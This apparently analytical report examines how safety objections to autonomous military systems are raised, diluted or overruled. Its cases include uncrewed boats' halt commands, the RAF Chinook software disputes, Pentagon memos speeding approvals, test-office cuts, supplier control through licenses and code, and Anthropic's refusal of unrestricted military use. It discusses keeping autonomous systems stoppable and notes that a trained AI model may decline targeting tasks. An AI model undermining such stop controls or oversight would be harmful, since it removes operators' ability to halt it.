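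The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million after two boats collided in July, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and integrity of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". BlackSea and Saronic, which built the boats, declined to comment.

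Senior officials were in some ways more skeptical than the program's staff. In April the Navy's drone-boat purchasing unit celebrated a successful software demonstration on LinkedIn. Colin Carroll, then chief of staff to Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg, replied that he had a feeling changes were coming to the program. In July Feinberg questioned Navy officials about whether the boats were worth their cost, and by August the unit was under review. Feinberg's reported concerns about capability and money differed from the sailors' fears, but either could slow a program down.

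The people running Replicator, the Pentagon program behind the trials, also held off on arming the boats. According to Manson, they were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. They were less than two months from a deadline to deliver thousands of drones, and they delivered hundreds. About a year later, the Navy took the same type of boat through its first live-fire exercise.

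#### The 85 percent solution

Anduril argues for going ahead despite known faults, saying that an 85 percent solution in soldiers' hands today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. Its engineers run thousands of tests a year, and the company admits that "we do fail … a lot." It cites the war in Ukraine, where heavy jamming early on left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent, and where Anduril redesigned one of its own after watching it struggle. Engineers in a laboratory would probably have taken much longer to find what needed changing.

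This is a good argument for weapons that sometimes miss. It works less well for stop controls, because the cost of a failed stop may fall on someone who gains nothing from early delivery, such as the captain of a support boat. Suppose Anduril's 85% were the success rate of a halt command sent to a group of 30 boats. On average 4.5 of them would keep going, and the chance that all 30 would stop is

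0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.008, or less than 1%.

An engineer could accept early delivery of a boat with a mediocre camera but still refuse to let it sail with a mediocre stop control. Applying a single "85 percent" standard to the whole boat obscures this difference.

### Labels, requirements and remits

In August 2025, the U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) described the service as "experimenting with" the boat. By then, BlackSea was building dozens a month and the Navy had committed at least $160 million. The Navy could still have been experimenting, since it may need many boats to test swarms. Because the boat was unarmed, it didn't need a senior review, whether or not it was called an experiment. For an armed autonomous boat, that label would affect whether a review was needed.

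There seems to be no well-documented case of officials relabeling a weapon as a prototype, or as semi-autonomous, to get around a particular objection. This may be because it doesn't happen, or because people who choose the label early enough never face a formal objection.

Examples of relaxed requirements are easier to find. The British National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) included the Chinook Mk 2 among its case studies. According to Public Finance's *Defence Ministrys £60m blunders* (2000), the auditors found that the Ministry of Defence had accepted some equipment before fully testing it and later discovered major design faults. The ministry had also disregarded original requirements in order to push equipment into service. When it accepted faulty equipment subject to provisos, it sometimes failed to pursue them.

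The main weakness of approval with a promised fix is that the provisos can go unpursued, as these did. Once the buyer accepts the equipment, it can no longer refuse delivery, so the supplier has less reason to hurry. The auditors also found that using equipment on operations can make its warranty hard to enforce. If the Navy deploys the patrol boat before the new radio exists, the supplier could argue that salt water or rough handling caused the fault.

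A reorganization can narrow an objector's remit even when nobody intends to silence objections. In *XV230 Chapter 13* of the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave criticized a Ministry of Defence reorganization that included a shift from grouping staff by function to grouping them by project. Specialists who work in one department can compare faults across many aircraft. If the ministry spreads them among project teams, each specialist knows one aircraft well and answers to the person responsible for delivering it.

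Hegseth's limits on repeat reviews of counter-drone weapons and the proposed cut to the operational test office's budget could each narrow a safety board's remit in a similar way.

### How a caveat disappears

The Mull of Kintyre inquiries also show how a technical caveat can be lost before it reaches senior officials. This example concerns blame for the crash, not the FADEC release. The accident inspector, Tony Cable, said he could not positively verify that the aircraft had been working properly before the impact. He also said he had found no evidence of a malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, except possibly a fault in a radar altimeter.

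The RAF's board of inquiry gave weight to both and declined to find the pilots negligent. Air Vice Marshal Sir John Day, who reviewed its report, concluded that they had flown "a serviceable aircraft" into high ground and were negligent to a gross degree, although nobody could verify that the aircraft had been working. Philip and colleagues found that Day had disregarded Cable's statement about the aircraft's condition and used his own judgment instead.

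When officials first put the finding to the defense secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, they did not tell him that the board and its reviewers had disagreed, or that RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Campaign4Change reports that Rifkind later changed his mind about blaming the pilots and said officials had given him incomplete information. He had been unaware of FADEC's history of problems.

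Technical objections can get lost without anyone conspiring to suppress them. Each official shortens the file for a busier person, and a caveat is the easiest part to cut. If each of four people in a chain keeps the caveat 80% of the time, it reaches the top in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). A statement such as "the software is unverified" is especially likely to be cut, because it reports no fault and a hurried reader may take it as good news.

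The RAF had a chance to reduce this danger in 1983, when a working party recommended separating accident investigation from the chain of command. Senior officers rejected the recommendation but accepted the "no doubt" rule as a safeguard for dead aircrew. This stricter rule gave less protection than a separate investigator might have, because the officers it was meant to restrain also interpreted it. They received poor legal advice and applied the rule wrongly.

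### The Chinooks that stayed on the ground

Britain had another software problem with the Chinook a few years later, and this time safety requirements kept the aircraft on the ground. In 1995 the ministry ordered eight Chinook Mk 3s for special operations, with a modified cockpit computer system intended to save money. Boeing delivered them in 2001, but they could not fly. The ministry had failed to secure access to key source code, according to 4NI's *RAF helicopter delays could have put lives at risk*, and couldn't show that the aircraft were airworthy without it.

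The Public Accounts Committee had criticized the release of the Mk 2, and it later criticized the consequences of keeping the Mk 3 grounded. The committee's chairman, Edward Leigh, said in UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) that the resulting shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan had heightened the risk to British troops' lives. With fewer helicopters, troops made more of their journeys on dangerous roads.

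The ministry filled part of the gap left by the grounded Mk 3s by fitting Mk 2 helicopters with a bolt-on package for night flying. According to the news report *Appalling*, the package made the Mk 2s harder to fly and was a key risk to their airworthiness. Leigh doubted whether the ministry should accept that risk. Keeping the Mk 3s grounded therefore shifted some of the danger to road travel and other helicopters.

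This doesn't show that the ministry should have flown the Mk 3s, because nobody knows how many accidents they would have had. Leigh put most of the blame on the original decision to buy them. An engineer could have prevented the problem far more cheaply by insisting on access to the source code in 1995 than by refusing to certify the finished aircraft.

Officials can help the engineers' case by relaxing the right requirement. The ministry eventually decided to downgrade the Mk 3s to the Mk 2 standard so that they could serve in Afghanistan in 2010. It gave up some of the performance it had wanted but still demanded evidence of safety.

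### Should engineers have a veto?

The case for giving engineers a veto is that they understand the fault best and have less to gain from on-time delivery. Airworthiness authorities already have something close to a veto. It would also block most of the ways to overrule an objection listed in the table above, because a program manager could no longer proceed on the basis of a signature or a promised fix.

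But an engineer sees only part of what is at stake. Suppose a safety engineer suspects a fault in the patrol boat's software. If the fault exists, it will kill an average of two people every six months. Crewed patrols in place of the boats kill an average of 0.2 people in the same period, as in the earlier example. (Both figures are invented.) Keeping the boats in harbor saves lives on average if

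probability of the fault × 2 > 0.2,

which means a probability above 10%. If the engineer puts it at 20%, officials should listen to her, even though four in five warnings like hers would turn out to be false.

If a war makes the crewed patrols four times as dangerous, they will kill an average of 0.8 people every six months, and the threshold will rise to 40%. The engineer's estimate of 20% is now below the threshold, so her warning should be overruled, even though the software hasn't changed. The commander knows how dangerous the patrols have become, but has to ask the engineer for her estimate to compare it with the threshold.

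It is also unclear who would hold the veto. In the Chinook dispute, Boscombe Down and EDS-Scicon doubted the software while its manufacturer defended it. In the drone-boat trials, the warning came from sailors, and the company's engineers presumably thought they could fix the fault. Letting any qualified objector stop a program would stop nearly all of them, but naming one objector would give program managers a strong interest in who gets that job.

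A veto could also discourage engineers from raising doubts. An engineer who can record doubts without consequence may write down a dozen. If each one would halt a program worth billions, her manager will press her to be certain first, and she may keep to herself the doubt officials most needed to hear because she is only 20% sure of it.

Narrower powers avoid some of these problems. Boscombe Down could refuse to risk its own crews, and its restrictions came to bind other crews too, even though its advice against release was not binding. The patrol boat's tester could be given similar powers to keep her own staff away from a boat that doesn't stop reliably and to set limits that apply until someone fixes the fault. An official who wanted to deploy the boat without those limits would have to reject them explicitly and give a reason. The official could still overrule her, but not by leaving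 her objections out of the summary.

These powers would have drawbacks. Restrictions can be burdensome, as the 18-tonne limit was, although the ministry called its effect on operations modest. An official required to give a written reason can give a poor one, but even a poor reason would leave evidence of what the official knew, which is missing from the public record of the May 2025 trial.

### The warnings nobody hears about

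The known cases probably make officials look worse than they are, because accidents lead to inquiries that uncover old memos. When officials overrule a warning and no accident follows, the warning usually doesn't become public.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials overrule 200 warnings and the predicted accident follows in ten cases. The public hears about eight of those ten cases and only four of the other 190. The accident followed in 67% of the cases the public knows about (eight of 12), but in only 5% of all cases. Someone who judged officials by the published cases would wrongly conclude that the accidents engineers predict usually happen.

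A warning can be right even if nothing happens. A tester who says a boat has a one-in-ten chance of killing someone should expect no death nine times out of ten. To check her judgment, a researcher would have to collect many such warnings and see whether about a tenth were followed by a death. It would be misleading to leave out the cases without a death or to count them as errors.

Anduril complained that journalists had picked a handful of failures out of thousands of tests. Readers do need the number of tests to interpret a list of failures, and the company could publish it. It could also publish the severity of each failure, because a high success rate would not excuse a fault that could kill someone.

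The public knows about the testers' 1993 objection to the Chinook Mk 2 largely because of the crash, which may have been unrelated to the objection. Other programs may have had equally serious disputes that remain obscure because no accident drew attention to them.

Successful objections are also hard to find. If an engineer persuades her program manager to replace a radio before the first patrol, there is no accident to investigate, and the boat appears never to have had a problem. Cases in which officials were more cautious than their engineers may be just as hard to find, especially if the weapon was secret.

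The incident repository in the Senate committee's text might not record objections that officials overruled without an incident following, or objections that led to an unpublicized repair. Nobody can calculate how often the engineers are right without records of both kinds.

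## How budgets and approval deadlines change the burden of proof

When the evidence about a stop control is inconclusive, the default outcome tends to settle the argument. Evidence about new systems is inconclusive so often that the default can matter more than the engineering. If a boat can't deploy without a reviewer's approval, the program has to show that the boat is safe. If it can deploy unless somebody objects, the burden shifts to the reviewer, who has to show that it is dangerous.

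### What forty test runs can prove

Suppose the patrol boat's stop command must have a failure rate below 5%, and whoever carries the burden of proof must make their case with 95% confidence.

| Runs | Failures | If the program must prove safety | If the reviewer must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 to 4 | Boat stays in harbor | Boat deploys |
| 40 | 5 or more | Boat stays in harbor | Boat stays in harbor |
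| 93 | 0 or 1 | Boat deploys | Boat deploys |
| 93 | 2 to 8 | Boat stays in harbor | Boat deploys |
| 93 | 9 or more | Boat stays in harbor | Boat stays in harbor |

With only 40 runs, the program can't prove that its boat meets the limit even with a perfect record, because a boat that fails 7% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing one. The reviewer would also have trouble proving that a boat exceeds the limit. She needs at least five failures, and a boat that fails 10% of the time, twice the limit, would produce that many only about 37% of the time. The two failures in forty runs from the earlier examples aren't enough to prove either case, so the outcome depends on the default.

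The default also affects who wants more testing. A program has a reason to buy extra test runs if it must prove safety, but is better off with few if it can deploy unless someone proves danger.

If no one responds by the deadline, the decision can also go to a more senior official. The burden of proof then depends on which risks that official has been told to worry about.

### The counter-drone memorandum

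Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 28, 2026, which he reissued in corrected form on November 5, changes the default in this way. It concerns weapons and sensors that bases use against drones, which may need permission to use a radio frequency, a cybersecurity approval, a weapons safety review and a legal review before anyone can switch them on.

Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk, according to the Pentagon's release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Every barrier to approval needs a named owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. If an authority does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Under the corrected copy, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization, Vincent reports. A denial also needs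 a signed explanation.

A request left unanswered for 30 days is not automatically approved, but it goes to the secretary's staff. If a reviewer needs 45 days to test a counter-drone gun's radio cutoff beside a ship's radar, she has to justify the last 15 to the office of the secretary, who wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

The memo makes refusing more work than approving. A refusal produces a signed document and a report to the task force. The release mentions no matching report for an approval, although someone must still sign for the remaining risk under the ordinary safety rules. The task force also favors speed. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". A reviewer who is 20% sure of a fault will probably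 find it easier to approve.

But a reviewer who is confident of her objection benefits, because her signed refusal goes to a senior body and is much harder to overlook than a caveat in someone else's summary.

#### Interim approvals and repeat reviews

The memo directs authorities to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. A time-limited approval could suit the radio cutoff well. The reviewer could clear the gun for 60 days at desert bases, where no ship's radar interferes, and finish her tests during that time. When the approval expires, the burden of proof returns to the program. But this works only if someone enforces the expiry date, because taking a gun away from a base that relies on it is harder than not delivering it in the first place.

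The rule against repeating a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk puts a different burden on the reviewer. A software update presumably counts as a change, so it could justify another review. But the supplier may say that the update creates no new risk, and the reviewer may need that review to check.

Reusing a review saves time but gives up a second chance to catch mistakes. If one review misses a given fault 20% of the time, and a second, independent review is equally reliable, both would miss it only 4% of the time. The task force will keep common hazard assessments for everyone to use, so every service will benefit from the good ones but could repeat any mistakes in the bad ones.

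#### What stays in force

The memo does not change existing rules on the operational use of counter-drone systems, including the law that governs how the Pentagon defends designated sites in the United States. It does not authorize anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members. Lawyers still review the weapons, generally within ten days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memo, delivering equipment counts as success only once operators can use it lawfully and safely. In November, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reported a separate agreement between federal agencies on protecting civilians during counter-drone operations.

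Some of the delays the Pentagon wants to end have little to do with safety. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the services were keeping separate, differing lists of the sites that qualified for protection. Merging the lists would not deprive a safety engineer of any evidence. Cutting cybersecurity approval from months to days or weeks, as the memo proposes, could do so, because that check might reveal that an enemy could forge the weapon's stop command.

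The memo doesn't cover the patrol boat, which is not a counter-drone system, but budgets and deadlines have much the same effect there.

### Dates, expiring money and prototype contracts

A fixed delivery date makes lateness visible. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) set the end of 2026 as the date for equipping every squad with low-cost drones. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy (2026) requires leading AI projects to show progress to the deputy secretary every month and to hold a first demonstration by users within six months. A missed demonstration is much easier to notice than a stop command that nobody has tested under jamming, unless the demonstration includes jamming.

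Expiring money adds a second deadline. Congress usually makes research money available for two years and most procurement money for three, after which a program can't sign new contracts with it. Suppose the patrol boat's manager has $40 million that expires on September 30. In July a tester reports that the boat doesn't respond to its halt command under jamming, and a better radio won't be ready until November. If the manager waits for the radio, she loses the money, and next year's budget planners may conclude that she didn't need it.

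She has another choice, because signing a contract and accepting a boat are separate acts. She can commit the money in September under a contract that lets the Navy refuse any boat that hasn't passed the stop test. An engineer who can't delay the signature should concentrate on the acceptance terms.

The money for the repair may also have to come from a different fund. Redesigning a radio normally takes research funds, while buying boats takes procurement funds, and a manager needs approval from above to move money between them. A program can therefore have enough money to buy 20 more boats with the old radio but not enough to fix the radio.

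The Pentagon often buys prototypes through *other transactions*, agreements exempt from most federal procurement regulations, so that it can hire companies that would not put up with the usual paperwork. Military Standard 882E binds a supplier only if the contract includes it, and because these agreements start with few standard terms, someone has to think of adding it. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often give the same company the production work without a new competition. The stop control that engineers put together for a demonstration may then go into the whole fleet.

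A related route, the *middle tier of acquisition*, lets programs build prototypes or field proven technology quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has raised concerns that the services may be using it "to avoid operational and live fire testing requirements", according to an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In February 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Motives are hard to establish because program managers who only wanted to move fast would choose the same route as those who wanted to avoid testing.

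Programs also pay for much of their own testing, so each extra run uses money the manager would rather spend on something else. If she pays for only 20 test stops under jamming, a boat that fails 3% of the time has a 54% chance of passing them all. Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%, but "no failures in testing" will look good in a summary. Paying testers from a central budget would remove the temptation to save money by testing less, though testers who don't have to pay for the runs might ask for more than the results are worth.

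### Cuts to the operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who must approve major programs' test plans, is supposed to correct for some of these incentives. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, so the order cut its staff by a little over half. GAO counted authorized civilian posts instead and found a 76% cut, from 126 to 30.

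Hegseth justified the reorganization by saying an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support agility or the efficient use of resources, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. In their letter, the lawmakers asked for the analysis behind that figure and complained that, as of May 2026, the department had provided nothing to justify the reorganization.

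The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) refers to several factors behind that reduction, so the staff cut may not explain all of it. The workload still rose, from 2.1 programs per authorized civilian post before the cut to 5.8 after it. The increase is smaller, from 2.8 to 3.8, if the count includes military staff and leaves out posts that were vacant before the cut. Neither ratio includes the lost contractors, who managed the test data. Staff told GAO that they had lacked access to those data for about two months, and that some of them were now overseeing programs in fields they didn't know.

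GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". In the case of a stop control, a tester from this office might write that a boat's halt command worked in calm water but that nobody had tried it under jamming. If no one records the missing jamming test, an untested control looks much like a sound one. By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, so outsiders can no longer easily check what earlier testers wrote.

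The administration asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, the Arms Control Association reports. It is unclear how much of the proposed cut just reflects the 2025 order. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and the lawmakers say the department isn't meeting that requirement.

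The official case for the cut deserves some weight because the services have their own operational testers, and two teams reading the same data can waste months. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cut could speed up fielding, though they feared the loss of independent oversight. But the redundancy argument depends on whether the services' testers can take over the work, and the lawmakers' letter refers to the services reducing their test capabilities too.

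### One manager for unmanned systems

On June 29, 2026, Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager authority over small and medium-sized drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, autonomy software and counter-drone systems. The largest acquisition programs and one Navy boat program are exempt. The patrol boat would probably fall within the portfolio.

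| The manager's power | What it could mean for the boat's stop control |
|---|---|
| Decide whether designated programs move to the next stage | The manager can require a working halt command first, or go ahead without one |
| Set safety certification standards | The manager can tighten or relax the permitted failure rate |
| Direct budgets and propose moving money | The manager can find funds for the better radio |
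| Oversee operational testing and decide when mass production starts | The manager judges tests of a program the manager also directs |
| Halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows | The manager can keep a dangerous boat in harbor |

The memo doesn't mention risk acceptance, so the Navy's acquisition executive probably still signs for High risks. But the manager can now influence almost everything that leads up to that signature, including the standard the boat must meet. The manager also contributes to the performance evaluations of staff on loan from other offices and can decide what information about the portfolio is classified. Pentagon organizations must coordinate with the manager before speaking to Congress about these programs, including their testing.

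This much power in one office could help an engineer. If she persuades the manager that the radio is dangerous, the manager can find the money, change the schedule and stop deliveries. No one person could do all three when separate offices held those powers. If she fails, she has few others to appeal to. The deputy secretary settles budget disputes and receives monthly progress reports on the portfolio, and the memo tells everyone involved that "speed of execution is paramount."

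#### Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on September 30, 2026, as a one-year effort to create the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead it from within the manager's organization. The project is due to produce a working command by October 1, 2027, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, according to a memo obtained by Vincent.

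The project will also try what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", which brings together operators, engineers and companies and moves money and decisions closer to front-line units. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will serve as tests, according to Marine Corps Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In an October 19 letter, West and Strasiser wrote that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper."

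That is a demanding standard for a weapon's ability to hit targets. Combat is a much poorer test of whether anyone can stop the weapon, because operators seldom try. If they call off 2% of attacks, as in the earlier example, 500 attacks produce about ten stop commands. Even if all ten work, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 stop commands without a failure, or about 2,950 attacks. Exercises are a better test because the organizers can order as many stops as they like. But they have to choose to include them, and a competition that counts only hits gives a supplier no reason to improve the halt command.

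The National Law Review expects the manager's office to handle developmental testing, which checks a design while engineers can still change it. A joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The unit that tests a boat would then also be waiting to use it, so a negative report from its testers could keep their own colleagues from getting any boats.

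The Senate committee's defense bill would change this arrangement only in part. Section 917 would authorize the committee's version of the command, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and testers. Another provision relies on the Pentagon's independent test office to check autonomous weapons. If both provisions became law and the budget cut also went through, the command's own testers would probably do most of the testing.

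### The case for speed

The strongest evidence for faster approvals comes from Ukraine. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying that better drones can appear before the purchase of the previous ones is complete. At Quantico, Hegseth drew a broader lesson from the war, saying that no single type of drone wins wars and that what matters is a system built to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

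Slow reviews can also be unsafe. If the enemy changes its jamming every two months and a review takes three, the reviewer will approve the patrol boat's stop command against jamming that the enemy no longer uses. A more thorough review would take longer and make this worse. Repeating a short test often would help more. At five minutes per attempt, a crew could complete 59 stops in about five hours, so they could rerun the test in one condition in a day after each software update. Testing the stop command takes far less time than testing everything else the boat does, so the need for speed is a weak argument for skipping it.

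Delay can also kill people, and how many depends on where the weapon is going. In an invented example, a three-month safety review holds up counter-drone guns for 20 bases. Each base has a 1% chance per month of a drone attack in which the gun would save an average of two lives, so the review costs

20 × 3 × 0.01 × 2 = 1.2 lives.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the guns have a fault that would kill an average of three bystanders across all the bases in that time. The review then prevents 0.3 deaths on average, fewer than the delay would cause, so the bases should get the guns now. If the chance of an attack is only 0.1% per month, the delay causes 0.12 deaths on average, and the review is worth waiting for.

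The first set of numbers might fit bases in a war zone, and the second is closer to bases at home. The counter-drone memo is largely about American airspace, where recent drone incursions have mainly raised fears of surveillance. Civilians also live beside many of these bases and fly over them. Delay should count as a risk in both places, but not with the same weight.

### Whether early testing saves time

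Speed and testing conflict less if testing starts early. In a December 2025 report, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently reflect leading practices, such as involving testers early. GAO called these practices "essential to delivering relevant capabilities on timelines responsive to users' needs". The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending, including the middle tier, largely omitted them. According to the lawmakers' letter, the department had acted on none of the report's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

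This is the judgment of auditors who have examined many programs, but the letter cites no measurement of how much time early testing saves. The Chinook Mk 3 supports their view, since settling access to its source code in 1995 would have avoided years on the ground, but it is only one case and was badly managed.

Whether an early test saves time probably depends on how likely a fault is. Suppose an early test of the boat's radio takes three weeks. If the test finds that the stop signal shares an antenna with the video feed, engineers need a month to change the drawings. If nobody notices until the boats are built, the repair takes eight months. Catching the fault early saves seven months, so the three-week test saves time on average if the chance of a fault is above about 10%. The chance could easily be higher than that for a new design, but might not be for a radio already used on 200 similar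 boats.

Program managers may still avoid early tests that would save time on average. If the first demonstration is due in six months, three weeks of testing would use up time before it, while an eight-month repair would fall mostly afterward and perhaps to a successor. Making the stop test part of the demonstration would change that incentive, because the program would then also miss its deadline if the boat ignored the halt command.

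## What suppliers control after delivery

A supplier can still influence a stop control after delivery. Depending on the design and the contract, it may be able to change the control, withdraw something the control relies on, or prevent anyone else from repairing it. For example, a boat that passes its stop test at the demonstration can fail the same test after a software update, which the supplier usually writes.

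### How a supplier keeps control

| Means | Example on the patrol boat | What would limit the supplier's power |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | The supplier replaces the program that handles the halt command | The Navy tests each update and can refuse or reverse it |
| License | The control software needs a new key every 30 days | A license that doesn't expire |
| Hosted service | The vessel recognizer runs on the supplier's computers ashore | A copy on the Navy's own computers |
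| Usage terms | The contract forbids letting the boat choose its own targets | Different terms, or a different supplier |
| Withheld source code or repair data | Navy technicians can't read the halt routine or replace its relay | Rights that the Navy buys along with the boat |
| Trained behavior | An AI model declines to help choose a target | Tests before deployment |

A supplier can unintentionally disable a boat through a license or hosted service. If jamming blocks the monthly license key, the control software could stop running mid-patrol. The stop control should therefore work without a valid license or a connection to the supplier. The company that provides the satellite link also affects whether a sailor can halt the boat. Where its service has no coverage, the halt command can't reach the boat, which follows its lost-link behavior instead.

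Usage terms, by contrast, have no physical effect on the boat. A supplier that can't see how the Navy uses its product can enforce them only by complaining, going to court or refusing further business.

### What the buyer needs to change a stop control

Suppose the Navy finds that the boat's ten-second link timer is too long and wants to shorten it to six. This might mean changing a single number in the code, but the Navy would need:

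- the source code, and the tools that turn it into a program the boat can run;
- the signing key, if the boat accepts only software that the supplier has approved;
- the wiring diagrams, which show whether the stop shares an antenna or battery with something else;
- the hazard log and test results, which may explain why the supplier chose ten seconds;
- the legal right to modify the software or hire another company to do it;
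- people who understand the code.

Without the code, testers can still send the halt command and time the response. They can show that the boat failed to respond to two of forty commands, but they may not be able to find out why.

Under American defense purchasing rules, the government generally gets broad rights to software it paid to develop and much narrower rights to software that a company developed at its own expense. The government may therefore get few rights to the code in a boat that a company designed with its own money. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, but doesn't require them to work for the government. A program's managers could argue that the supplier's own engineers meet this requirement.

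The Navy has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when rival companies still want the work. In a hypothetical example, the rights to the control software cost $3 million at that point. Five years later, the supplier can ask for $30 million because replacing the software would cost even more. At those prices, buying the rights early saves money on average if the chance of needing them is above 10%. Not buying them early can be very expensive, as it was with the grounded Chinook Mk 3s.

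Suppliers have good reasons to resist handing over their code. It may be a company's most valuable asset, and some companies would give up sales to the Pentagon rather than share it. Suppliers may also understand the stop control better than the buyer does. A technician who shortened the timer to six seconds could make the boat halt whenever high waves blocked its antenna, and the supplier could reasonably refuse liability for the consequences.

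The Navy could avoid part of this dispute by owning only a simple cutoff between the battery and the motor, with its own receiver. Building one would require little knowledge of the supplier's software. Navy engineers could inspect, repair and replace it even if they had no access to the boat's other systems. It would not disarm the weapon, which would need a similar device of its own.

### Retesting after an update

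After an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has gone through its first operational tests, the Department of Defense directive requires further testing of any change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must use the department's best available methods, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The directive doesn't list the critical safety features, so a program should name the halt command as one before the first update arrives.

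It is hard to prove that an update has not made a stop control worse. If the failure rate rose from 3% to 6%, testers would need about 750 stops with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking the new version against the original limit is much easier. A boat that now fails 6% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of completing the 59-run test without a failure.

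Even that becomes a burden if updates are frequent. Testing on a clear link and under jamming takes about ten hours per update, or more than 500 hours a year if updates are weekly. Automated tests on a copy of the boat's electronics could do much of this work overnight, but they wouldn't reveal a relay corroded at sea. The Navy could also ask the supplier to combine its updates, although an urgent security repair might then have to wait.

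### Changes written by AI

The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 covers an earlier stage, when someone writes the change. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. This code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and safety-critical changes also need human approval. Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used. If one version of a coding tool introduces a timing fault, this record would help engineers find every boat that might have the fault.

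The instruction also gives the buyer some power over companies that supply AI tools. MeriTalk reports that approved services for proprietary software must guarantee by contract that they won't use government data to train outside models. They must also let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

Human approval helps only if the reviewer can find the fault. The instruction, as published accounts describe it, does not require the reviewer to be independent of the team that wants the change. A developer who has approved a hundred correct suggestions may stop reading closely, much as Patriot crews came to trust their software. The rule also works only if someone labels the right functions. An AI-written change to the boat's video software might slow the processor and delay the halt command by three seconds without any change to the halt routine. A reviewer could easily miss this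 delay, which a timed stop test would catch.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest public dispute over supplier control began over the usage terms of Anthropic, an American AI company. Its Claude models write text and code and can use other software to carry out tasks. They are not weapons, but a military could use them to analyze intelligence, plan an attack or, in principle, choose a boat's targets.

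The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mostly undisputed history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military use had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

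In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

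*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Anthropic's chief executive refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve their reliability. He objected to domestic surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds, because AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased records into a picture of anyone's life. He offered to help with the transition if the Pentagon preferred another supplier.

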